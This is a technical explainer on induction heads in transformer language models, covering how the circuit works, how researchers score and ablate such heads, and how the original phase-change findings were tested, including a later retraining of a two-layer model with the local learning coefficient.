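# Replicating Induction Heads in Small Attention-Only Transformers and Other Architectures

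## How an induction head works

An induction head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. When a word appears a second time in a text, the induction head attends to whatever followed it the first time and makes that more likely to come next. For example, if "Ada Lovelace" has already appeared and the text then repeats "Ada", the head raises the probability of "Lovelace".

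Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), at the AI company Anthropic, described how induction heads work in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which studied transformers with at most two layers. Three months later, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reported that these heads form during a short period early in training, called the phase change, when the model also gets sharply better at using its context. Other researchers have since tried to reproduce these findings, some in retrained copies of the small models and others in quite different architectures.

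### Tokens, loss and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries. At every position, it assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. If it assigned probability $p$ to the token that actually comes next, the loss at that position is $-\ln p$, measured in nats. The loss is 0.69 nats for a probability of one half, 4.61 for one in a hundred, and 10.8 if all 50,000 tokens are given equal probability. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss. Even a drop of 0.1 nats in the average corresponds to raising the correct token's probability by a factor of about 1.1.

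Inside the transformer, each position has a vector that Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, $W_E t$, where $t$ identifies the token and $W_E$ is a learned matrix. Each layer reads the vector and adds its output to it. After the last layer, another matrix, the unembedding $W_U$, converts the result into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The softmax function (exponentiate, then divide by the total) turns the logits into probabilities.

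Each layer only adds to the vector, so the second layer can read what the first wrote unless some component erases it. In most of the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, the vector has 768 dimensions and a single attention head works with 64 of them, so the vector can hold a copy of one token and the embedding of another in separate subspaces.

Ordinary transformers alternate attention layers with feed-forward layers (MLPs), which process each position separately. An attention-only transformer leaves out the feed-forward layers. In both, only attention moves information between positions.

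### The two halves of an attention head

Each attention layer contains several heads that run side by side. At position $i$, a head computes a query vector $q_i = W_Q x_i$ from the residual stream $x_i$. It also computes a key vector $k_j = W_K x_j$ for position $i$ itself and every position before it. The dot product of query and key gives a score, and softmax converts the scores into attention weights that sum to 1:

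$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad j \le i .$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of dimensions the head works with. The head then adds to position $i$ a weighted mixture of what it reads elsewhere:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect only the attention pattern, and only through their product $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$. $W_V$ and $W_O$ likewise act only through their product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. So a head splits into a QK circuit, which determines where it attends, and an OV circuit, which determines what it writes when it attends there. For a head in the first layer, multiplying these products by the embedding and unembedding matrices gives two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$ holds the attention score for each pair of tokens,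 and $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ holds the effect of each attended token on each logit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries.

A one-layer attention-only model contains little more than these tables. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a set of skip-trigrams, rules of the form "if *keep* came earlier and the current token is *in*, make *mind* more likely". Many of its heads copy by attending to an earlier token that could plausibly come next and raising its probability. That plausibility is based on statistics learned in training. The model doesn't track what followed the current token earlier in the same text.

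### The circuit on five tokens

Suppose a text consists of a start-of-text marker followed by the words *lamp*, *frog*, *salt*, *lamp*. This fits the pattern A B ... A, where *lamp* is A and *frog* is B, so an induction head at the second *lamp* (position 5) should predict *frog*. The circuit needs two heads in different layers. Some researchers number these layers 0 and 1 and others 1 and 2, so it is safer to call them "first" and "second".

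| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds | Match with the query "lamp" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | nothing of use | no |
| 2 | lamp | preceded by start marker | no |
| 3 | frog | preceded by lamp | yes |
| 4 | salt | preceded by frog | no |
| 5 | lamp | preceded by salt | no |

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At position 3, it copies *lamp* from position 2 into the residual stream, in a different subspace from the one that holds *frog*, so position 3 now carries both its own token and the previous one.

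In the second layer, the induction head at position 5 builds its query from the current token, *lamp*. It builds its keys from the subspace that the previous-token head wrote to. Only the key at position 3 matches the query. If that match scores 5 and every other position scores 0, softmax gives position 3 a weight of $e^5/(e^5+4)$, or 0.97.

The OV circuit then reads the other subspace at position 3, the one containing *frog*, and writes a vector to position 5. The unembedding converts this vector into a higher logit for *frog*. Suppose *frog* had a probability of 0.01 beforehand, and its logit rises by 4 while the other logits don't change. Its probability rises to 0.36, and if *frog* comes next, the loss falls from 4.61 nats to 1.03.

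The attended token's identity has almost no effect on where the head attends, as Olsson and colleagues point out, but it alone determines what the head writes. The rule therefore works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. When the current token has not appeared earlier, as at position 2, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues describe attend to the start marker and have almost no effect.

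### K-composition, and why one standard head is not enough

The step that makes this work is that the induction head computes its keys from something an earlier head wrote. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition. It shows up directly in the algebra. After the first layer, and counting only the previous-token head, the residual stream at position $j$ is

$$x_j = W_E t_j + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} W_E t_{j-1} .$$

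Put this into the induction head's attention score, with a query that comes straight from the present token's embedding, and leave out the scaling factor:

$$s_{ij} = t_i^\top W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E\, t_j \;+\; t_i^\top W\, t_{j-1}, \qquad W = W_E^\top W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} W_E .$$

The term in $t_j$ compares the current token with the candidate token. The term in $t_{j-1}$ compares the current token with the one just before the candidate. If $W$ has large positive entries on its diagonal, the score is high exactly when the current token is the same as the one just before the candidate.

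A standard head in the first layer has only the term in $t_j$, because its score depends only on the two tokens it compares and their positions. In the sequence *lamp, frog, salt, frog, lamp*, the two *frogs* have different predecessors, but a single head gives them the same score for content. A head can favour a fixed distance, such as "three tokens back", but the earlier *lamp* might be at any distance. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), which studies models with two attention layers and one head in each, states that B and the second A initially share no information. Architectures that mix neighbouring tokens before attention avoid this restriction, so one layer can be enough.

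Heads can also compose through the query (Q-composition) or through the values they read (V-composition), and Q-composition can produce the same behaviour. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compares the K-composition and Q-composition versions. In the Q-composition version, a first-layer head at the second *lamp* attends to the first *lamp* and copies its position, 2. The second-layer head uses this to form a query that matches position 3. This only works if the residual stream holds information about position. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of this mechanism in GPT-2, an OpenAI model that adds position vectors to its embeddings. Their own models do not add these vectors and rely mainly on K-composition.

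Real circuits are also more complicated than the five-token example. Elhage and colleagues measured composition between two heads by comparing the size of the product of their matrices with the sizes of the matrices themselves. A software bug distorted the diagram they first published. In the corrected version, K-composition with the previous-token head is as prominent as before, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so they can match on more than a single word.

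### Recognising an induction head by its behaviour

Tracing matrices like this is feasible in a two-layer attention-only model but much harder in a model with feed-forward layers. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined induction heads by what they do on a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token (prefix matching) and if its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). The tokens are random so that only the repetition makes them predictable. On ordinary text, a head that attends to plausible next words would often attend to the right token by chance.

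The prefix-matching score is the average attention that a head pays to the correct token. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) defines it for a sequence of $N$ tokens that appears twice. The token at position $m$ comes up again at position $N+m$, and the correct target is then position $m+1$, so the score is

$$\frac{A_{N+1,\,2} + A_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + A_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1} .$$

For a hand calculation, let $N = 4$ and let the sequence be *lamp, frog, salt, door, lamp, frog, salt, door*. The sum takes in the attention from positions 5, 6 and 7. An invented head might have these attention weights there:

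| Attending from | 1 lamp | 2 frog | 3 salt | 4 door | 5 lamp | 6 frog | 7 salt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 lamp | 0.10 | **0.80** | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | | |
| 6 frog | 0.20 | 0.05 | **0.60** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | |
| 7 salt | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.03 | **0.85** | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The bold entries are the targets, and the score is $(0.80 + 0.60 + 0.85)/3 = 0.75$. A perfect previous-token head would score 0 here. A head that spread its attention evenly would score 0.17 because the sequence is so short, which could be mistaken for weak induction. With $N = 50$, it would score about 0.014.

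Scores from different papers are not always comparable. Olsson and colleagues repeat 25 random tokens four times after a start marker and average over ten sequences. Their written recipe mistakenly describes attention to tokens that "preceded" the earlier copy; the head attends to the token after it. Ji-An and colleagues divide the attention on target positions by all the attention in the pattern. An ideal pattern would score 1 on their measure, but a real head cannot get much above one half on a sequence that appears only twice, because tokens in the first copy have no earlier match and their attention still counts in the denominator. The invented head above would get at most 0.41.

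There is also no natural cut-off score for an induction head, so the number of induction heads counted in a model depends on the cut-off chosen. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, found that about 3% of the heads in Meta's Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or higher, with a few up to 0.98. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) instead looks for the bend in the curve of sorted scores, but always excludes heads below 0.1 and keeps those above 0.3.

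For the copying score, Olsson and colleagues pass the head's output directly through the unembedding, subtract the mean logit and keep only the increases. They then calculate the attended token's share of the total increase across the tokens in the sequence. They rescale this share so that −1 means the head raises only other tokens' logits and 1 means it raises only the attended token's logit.

Researchers disagree about whether the second test, for copying, is necessary. Crosbie and Shutova use prefix matching alone, arguing that many heads copy but few match prefixes. However, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces heads to the training examples that shaped them, got worse results when its probe measured only the attention pattern and not what the head writes. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) applied both criteria to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,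 a close relative of Llama-3-8B, and only seven heads passed, whereas three per cent of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads would be about thirty. The thresholds also differ, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to the copying test, but prefix matching alone is evidence only about where a head attends.

### Reading the weights

Elhage and colleagues had an earlier test that needs no input text at all. It uses the eigenvalues of the table $M = W_U W_{OV} W_E$. An eigenvector of $M$ is a combination of tokens $v$ for which $Mv = \lambda v$. If the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is positive, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination, which is roughly what copying means. The summary statistic is

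$$\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|},$$

and it runs from −1 to 1. In a vocabulary of two tokens, a head that raises each token's own logit by 1 has eigenvalues 1 and 1 and scores 1. A head that raises the other token's logit instead has eigenvalues 1 and −1 and scores 0. A random matrix should also come out near 0.

The same statistic applies to the matching matrix $W$ from the K-composition term, where positive eigenvalues mean that the head gives higher attention scores to equal tokens. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analysed, every induction head scored close to the maximum on both. This tested the theory because they had selected the heads for strong composition, which could just as well have produced negative eigenvalues. Olsson and colleagues later confirmed that the weight-based measures agree well with the behavioural scores in small attention-only models.

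The statistic can mislead, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -3 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

has both eigenvalues equal to 2 and therefore a perfect score of 1, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit. Positive eigenvalues show copying on average and do not guarantee it for each token.

*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) introduces another weights-only measure, which can be used on larger models. It measures how strongly a head's weights are tied to the model's rotary position encoding, which builds relative position into queries and keys. Across four models of 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with weaker ties tended to have higher induction scores, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74. In each model, the ten strongest induction heads fell within the lowest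 30% on this measure. Many other heads also fell in that range, so the measure can narrow a search for induction heads but cannot establish whether a given head performs induction.

### Ablation and activation patching

To test whether the model's predictions depend on a head, which none of these measures shows, researchers use ablation. They remove the head's contribution and record how the output changes. The simplest way is to overwrite the head's output with zeros, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value to the rest of the network. Some of the damage may therefore come from the unusual input rather than the lost information. Mean ablation instead substitutes the head's average output, and resample ablation substitutes its output on some other text. Olsson and colleagues also distinguish between full and pattern-preserving ablation. In a full ablation,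 everything downstream changes. In a pattern-preserving ablation, they first record all attention patterns, then zero the head and force later heads to keep the recorded patterns. The distinction matters for this circuit because a pattern-preserving ablation of a previous-token head leaves the induction head attending to the right place, and so misses the previous-token head's contribution through K-composition.

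Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value on another input, to test for one particular piece of information. Suppose the clean prompt is *lamp, frog, salt, lamp* and the corrupted prompt is *door, frog, salt, lamp*. In the corrupted run, *frog* is marked as preceded by *door*, so the induction head finds no match. If copying the previous-token head's output at *frog* from the clean run into the corrupted run restores the prediction of *frog*, that output was sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching from corrupted to clean shows whether it was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that neither result implies the other. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) patches between models rather than between prompts, inserting the output of a layer with previous-token heads from a partly trained model into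 an untrained copy. The highest prefix-matching score among the later, still random heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The effect is small, but it fits the idea that previous-token information comes first and induction builds on it.

Redundancy complicates both methods. If two heads can do the same job, removing one may change little. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backup components restored about 70% of what an ablation removed. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised model that patching a single component can flip a decision even when no single ablation does. Two-layer models often contain more than one induction head, so a small effect from removing one is weak evidence that induction is unimportant in the model.

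## The original experiments and their claims

The 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues studied very small models. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed more broadly that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They defined in-context learning as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, because it has more text to go on. They called their evidence "preliminary and indirect", and much of it comes from tracking models through training.

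### The 34 models

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" analysed 34 transformers, each from a single training run. Twelve are small models trained for the study, half of them attention-only and half with feed-forward layers. Six are "full-scale" models that Anthropic also used for other projects, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Another twelve have the same architectures as the small models but were trained only on internet books. The last four are two models with a modified attention layer and two ordinary models for comparison.

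| | Small models | Full-scale models |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 1 to 6 | 4, 6, 10, 16, 24 and 40 |
| Width of the residual stream | 768 | 512 to 5,120 |
| Heads per layer | 12 | 8 to 48 |
| Context length | 8,192 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
| Vocabulary | 65,536 tokens | 65,536 tokens |
| Length of training | 10,000 steps (about 10 billion tokens) | over 131,000 steps |
| Snapshots | 200, one every 50 steps | 14 or 15, each at about twice the step count of the last |
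| Head ablations | yes | no |

The main training data was filtered web text and internet books, with some smaller sources and about 10% Python code. No model trained on the same text twice. Snapshots of the small models are only about 50 million tokens apart, so the timing of a change is fairly precise. The full-scale models have much sparser snapshots.

### The in-context learning score

To measure in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues ran each snapshot on 10,000 texts of 512 tokens and compared the average loss at two positions:

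$$S = L_{50} - L_{500} .$$

If the average loss is 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the score is 0.4, and the geometric mean probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the later position. Their formal definition subtracts the earlier loss from the later one, so better models have more negative scores, but they mostly report the positive version.

They chose the 50th and 500th tokens "somewhat arbitrarily". By the 50th, a model can usually tell the language and type of document, and the 500th is near the end of the test texts. Later papers don't always use the same calculation. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* replaces the loss at the 50th token with the average over the first 50, which should give larger differences because the opening tokens of a text are hard to predict.

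The score's name can also mislead, because many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues discuss this meaning too, but preferred a measure that did not depend on a choice of tasks. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, recommend calling the score "token-loss difference" to distinguish the two meanings.

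In every model with more than one layer, the score starts below 0.15 nats, rises to about 0.4 during a short period early in training, and then stays there. Olsson and colleagues report that over 75% of the final score forms in this period. A rise from 0.15 to 0.4 would account for only 63% of the final score, so the typical starting value must be nearer 0.1.

The final score is also, surprisingly, about the same in a two-layer model and in the 13-billion-parameter one. The score is the difference between the losses at two positions, and the larger model has a lower loss at both. Most of its advantage appears within the first ten tokens of a text, before either position, so it largely cancels out in the subtraction. All the large models still scored about the same when Olsson and colleagues compared the loss at the last position, 8,192, with the loss at various earlier ones.

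They also looked at how the loss falls with token position, rather than comparing only the two positions used in the score. Before the phase change, the loss largely stops improving after about the 50th token. Afterwards, it keeps improving well beyond that point, so the jump in the score is not just a product of how they defined it.

### What else changes at the same time

A loss curve normally falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. During the phase change, it temporarily falls faster again. This is the "bump" in the training loss, though the loss does not go up. Olsson and colleagues describe the bump as the only part of training where the curve is not convex. The curve averages over many thousands of tokens, so most new abilities, such as arithmetic, would barely show on it.

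The prefix-matching scores of some heads rise sharply in the same period. In the small attention-only models these heads are in the last layer, and in the 24- and 40-layer models most of them are in the first half of the network.

One-layer models form no induction heads, their loss curve has no bump, and their in-context learning score never rises much. An earlier study of scaling had found that one-layer transformers don't follow the same trend as deeper ones, and Olsson and colleagues suggest that the lack of induction heads could be the reason.

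They also listed each snapshot's loss on one token from each of the 10,000 texts. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which these lists of 10,000 numbers vary most, to plot each model's path through training in two dimensions. The paths of all models with more than one layer turn sharply during the phase change.

Olsson and colleagues also checked individual tokens in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. After the phase change, the models are much better at finishing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An induction head would produce both effects. They point out that this is only one passage, but a general improvement in language modelling would not obviously cause the errors on "Mrs Potter".

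### When the phase change happens

The main text places the phase change at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, which is perhaps 1–2% of training for the large models. The details on the small models place it at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, or 10–30% of their training. Some copies of the text misprint "1–3 billion" as "13 billion", which can't be right because the small models trained on only about 10 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues do not explain why the two ranges differ.

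For the large models, the range of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is rough because the snapshots are far apart. In the four smaller full-scale models, the relevant snapshots are at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls within the range. A change that took two billion tokens would therefore look much the same as one that took 200 million.

Olsson and colleagues marked the phase change on their plots using the slope of the in-context learning score, so the score jumps inside the marked period by construction. They discovered that the loss bump, the appearance of induction heads and the turn in the training path also fall in this period.

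Olsson and colleagues also report that the phase change does not coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings. This is less clear for the small models, because their learning rate was still warming up until 1.5 billion tokens, and their phase change falls between 1 and 3 billion. A reduction in weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training, came at about 5 billion tokens, too late to cause the phase change in these models. They disclose the overlap with the warm-up but don't report any runs with a different schedule.

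### Removing heads one at a time

They regard ablations as by far their strongest evidence. They removed single heads from the small models throughout training and measured the effect on the in-context learning score, over 50,000 times in all. The six attention-only models have 252 heads in total, so removing each one at all 200 training snapshots takes 50,400 ablations.

The main results use pattern-preserving ablation, which zeroes a head's output but keeps the original attention patterns. This suits attention-only models because, once the patterns are fixed, the rest of the computation is linear except for a rescaling before the logits. Leaving out that rescaling, the logits at position $i$ are

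$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h W_U\, h_i ,$$

where $h_i$ is the output of head $h$ at that position. The first term depends only on the current token, so it cannot contain anything learned from the context. All in-context learning must come from the heads. Removing a head takes away its own term, plus whatever later heads had copied from its output.

From the start of the phase change until the end of training, almost all of the in-context learning in the small attention-only models came from the induction heads. The method used to measure this does not count what the previous-token heads contribute through K-composition.

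Removing one of the other heads usually raised the score. Olsson and colleagues explain that some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge of the language or the context. If an ablation damages the general knowledge, the context has more left to contribute. Suppose the loss is 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, and removing a head raises these to 3.2 and 2.7. The model is worse at both positions, but its score rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The effects of single ablations therefore cannot be read as percentages of the total score.

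A second measure avoids the score altogether. Let $\ell$ be the list of losses on the 10,000 sampled tokens. Olsson and colleagues computed how this list changed over the phase change, scaled the result to length 1, and compared it with the change from removing a head:

$$u = \frac{\ell_{\text{end}} - \ell_{\text{start}}}{\lVert \ell_{\text{end}} - \ell_{\text{start}} \rVert}, \qquad a_h = (\ell_{\text{without } h} - \ell)\cdot u .$$

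For induction heads, $a_h$ is negative, which means removing them partly undoes the phase change. This result is harder to dismiss than the one for the score because it concerns which tokens the model gets right and wrong.

There were some exceptions. In the six-layer attention-only model, a head that formed in the second half of training had a similar effect when removed, although it was not an induction head. In the six-layer model with feed-forward layers, removing one of the induction heads changed the score in the opposite direction from the others. The effects in the four-layer model with feed-forward layers were much less concentrated in a few heads. Olsson and colleagues list all three as unexplained. A single run of each model is not enough to tell whether they come from the architecture or from chance.

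Ablations are also harder to interpret when a model has feed-forward layers. Removing a head can shift the inputs to these layers and disrupt them, even if the head had no meaningful role. Conversely, a feed-forward layer that relies on two heads might still work fairly well after one is removed.

Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in the full-scale models because of the compute required, which they estimate grows as the number of parameters to the power 1.33. A full set of ablations would take about 10,000 times as much compute for a model with 13 billion parameters as for one with 13 million.

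### How they graded their evidence

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" presents six arguments and grades each one. The table shows the grades for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning, except for the last row, which gives the overall grade for the weaker claim that they account for some of it.

| Argument | Small, attention-only | Small, with feed-forward layers | Large |
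|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Heads and score change together | medium, correlational | medium, correlational | medium, correlational |
| 2. Changing the architecture shifts both | medium, interventional | medium, interventional | weak, interventional |
| 3. Ablating the heads lowers the score | strong, causal | medium, causal | no evidence |
| 4. Some induction heads do more than copy | no evidence | no evidence | plausibility |
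| 5. The mechanism should help with prediction | weak, mechanistic | no evidence | no evidence |
| 6. Large models resemble small ones | no evidence | no evidence | analogy |
| Overall, for "most" | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |
| Overall, for "some" | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |

The second argument is based on the modified models, in which a head can mix the previous token's key into the current token's key. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this as an early example of changing the architecture to control whether a mechanism forms.

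The fourth argument concerns three heads in the 13-billion-parameter model. All three count as induction heads on random text, but only one mainly repeats text literally. Another attends to the matching word when a sentence appears in English, French and German. The third works on made-up lists in which, for example, a month followed by an animal has the label 0 and a colour followed by a fruit has the label 3. It places about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category.

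These examples make it more plausible that induction heads contribute to sophisticated behaviour, but they don't show how common such heads are, because Olsson and colleagues selected them. The translation head also has a copying score of only 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.89 for the literal copier. The researchers suspect that later layers have to process the translation head's output further.

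### Other explanations for the results

The most serious alternative is that something else causes both the induction heads and the better use of context. The phase change might be the point at which a model first learns to combine heads in different layers. Induction heads would then be one of several results, and other combinations could cause part of the jump in the score. Olsson and colleagues consider this most likely in large models, which have more heads available for other combinations.

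Even in small models, ablation shows only that a trained model relies on its induction heads, not that their formation caused the original jump in in-context learning. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* later tested this more directly by changing the training data. In-context learning got worse when the changes suppressed the formation of induction heads and better when they encouraged it. Changing the data could also affect other mechanisms, but this is still better evidence of causation than induction heads and in-context learning increasing at the same time during training.

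The flat score after the phase change is ambiguous as well. The loss at the 50th token keeps falling during training, so the loss at the 500th must fall by the same amount for the difference to stay at 0.4 nats. Mechanisms other than induction heads may produce that further improvement. Olsson and colleagues therefore consider their case stronger for the phase change than for the end of training.

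Another problem is that all models trained on a given dataset received the same examples in the same order. If a particular passage set off the phase change, it would do so at the same point in every model, making their agreement less impressive than it looks. The models trained only on books went through the phase change in the same way, which makes this explanation less likely. But two datasets and one run per model provide little evidence of how much the timing varies by chance.

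*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) trained models with six combinations of batch size and context length, using three random seeds for each. The timing of induction head formation varied little between seeds but depended on batch size and context length, so there is no reason to expect other models to form them at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

### Claims that a replication can test

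Two outside researchers checked parts of the work, and their notes appear with the paper. A fuller replication has at least six separate claims to test and could confirm some while contradicting others.

1. A previous-token head and an induction head in a later layer form the circuit, mainly through K-composition. The detailed evidence from weights comes from one two-layer model.
2. A standard transformer needs at least two attention layers to form induction heads. A one-layer model with a high prefix-matching score on random text would be a counterexample, provided its architecture did not mix neighbouring tokens in some other way.
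3. Induction heads form abruptly. Testing this requires frequent snapshots, and ideally several runs with different data orders and learning-rate schedules.
4. Their formation coincides with the loss bump and the jump in the in-context learning score. This could be false even if the heads do form abruptly, for instance if the score began to rise well before they appeared.
5. Induction heads account for most of the in-context learning score. The answer may depend on the type of ablation and on whether researchers remove heads singly or together. It also need not carry over to learning a task from examples in the prompt.
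6. The same is true of larger models. Here a replication can go beyond the original by ablating heads in models with billions of parameters.

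## Retraining the two-layer model on text

Looking for induction heads in a two-layer model that somebody else has trained takes less compute than training a new one. This can show that the heads exist, but not how they formed. Testing the original claims about the phase change requires checkpoints (snapshots of the weights during training), and getting them usually means training a new model.

The most fully documented retraining comes from Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure develops in neural networks during training. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only transformer on ordinary text and followed it over 50,000 steps. They first called the paper "The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning" and published the final version in 2025.

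### A smaller model and less text

The Timaeus model is much smaller than the small models of Olsson and colleagues, and it saw about half as many tokens.

| | Olsson and colleagues, small models | Timaeus model |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the residual stream | 768 | 256 |
| Heads per layer | 12 | 8 |
| Dimensions per head | 64 | 32 |
| Context length | 8,192 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Vocabulary | 65,536 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
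| Attention weights in two layers | 4.7 million | 0.52 million |
| Tokens per training step | about 1 million | 102,400 |
| Training steps | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Tokens in total | about 10 billion | 5.12 billion |
| Tokens between snapshots | about 50 million | about 1 million |

Each attention layer has four square matrices (query, key, value and output), with sides equal to the model's width. The two layers therefore have $2 \times 4 \times 256^2 = 524{,}288$ attention weights in the Timaeus model and $2 \times 4 \times 768^2 = 4{,}718{,}592$ in the original, nine times as many. The Timaeus model has 3,355,016 parameters in total, most of them in the embedding and unembedding matrices.

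The token counts overstate how much text the model was trained on, because a vocabulary of 5,000 splits words into more pieces and each token covers less text. For example, "Dursley" becomes *D*, *urs* and *ley*. Short pieces probably also make induction more useful, because any unusual word that occurs twice gives the model several chances to copy. The small vocabulary also makes the weights easier to inspect, since the table of attention scores for every pair of tokens has 25 million entries, compared with 4.3 billion for the original vocabulary.

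The model made one pass through a filtered subset of the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of English text and code. Hoogland and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, which avoided the overlap between warm-up and the phase change that occurred in the original small models. The Timaeus model adds its position vectors only when it computes queries and keys, so the residual stream does not carry them directly. As in the original models, this favours K-composition over the alternative in which a head copies positions.

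### The local learning coefficient

Olsson and colleagues marked the phase change by the in-context learning score, whereas Hoogland and colleagues divided training into stages using the local learning coefficient (LLC). The LLC measures roughly how precisely the weights have to be set for the loss to stay low, and it does not involve attention heads or context. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different weight settings give the same predictions.

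Take all the weight settings near a minimum of the loss at which the loss is less than $\epsilon$ above that minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks too, roughly as

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda},$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. For a model with two weights and the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the region is a disc with area $\pi\epsilon$. Halving $\epsilon$ halves the area, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is only $w_1^2$ and the second weight has no effect, the region is a strip with a width proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, and $\lambda = 1/2$. A weight that enters as $w^4$ contributes only $1/4$, because the loss is very flat near zero. A low LLC thus means that many changes to the weights do little harm. It can also be read as a measure of complexity, with simpler solutions having lower values.

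Nobody can compute this volume for a real transformer, so Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC by disturbing the weights. From a checkpoint $w^*$, they took 200 small, noisy training steps, with a penalty that kept the weights close to $w^*$. They recorded the average loss $\bar{\ell}$ along the way and repeated the process 20 times. The estimate is

$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\,\bigl(\bar{\ell} - \ell(w^*)\bigr),$$

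where they set the factor $n\beta$ to $100/\ln 100 = 21.7$. If the LLC rises by 8.7, the same kind of disturbance costs 0.4 nats more than before. The procedure took about 200 GPU-hours for the main run, while training the model took about six.

A stage boundary is a checkpoint where the smoothed LLC curve is flat. The boundaries depend on the amount of smoothing, the checkpoint spacing and how flat the curve has to be, but once these are fixed, no one has to judge by eye where a stage ends.

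The absolute values need more caution. The theory defines the LLC at a minimum of the loss, and a model in the middle of training is usually not at one. A model of this size with no harmless directions would have an LLC of about 1.7 million, whereas the estimated changes over the whole run add up to 58. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) analyse the same model in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. They trust the ordering of the estimates more than their size, and the ordering is enough to find plateaus.

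### Five stages of training

The LLC curve divides the main run into five stages. The token counts here are the step numbers multiplied by 102,400.

| Stage | Steps | Billions of tokens | Change in loss (nats) | Change in LLC | Main development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | 0–0.09 | −2.33 | +26.4 | pairs of tokens (bigrams) |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | 0.09–0.67 | −1.22 | +22.5 | longer common phrases |
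| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | 0.67–0.87 | −0.18 | −1.57 | previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | 0.87–1.74 | −0.40 | +8.62 | induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | 1.74–5.12 | −0.34 | +1.77 | no major change found |

In LM1, the model learns which token tends to follow which. Its predictions come closest to the pair frequencies in the training data around the end of this stage, when they are only 0.3 nats worse than predictions made from those frequencies.

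In LM2, the model learns common sequences of three or four tokens, and also "skip" versions with a gap in the middle. To make sure the model wasn't just getting better at everything, Hoogland and colleagues compared its loss on the last token of 1,000 common sequences with its loss at the same position in ordinary text. The model also starts to use word order. Setting all position vectors to zero makes no noticeable difference to the loss before step 900, but after that it increases the loss by a growing amount.

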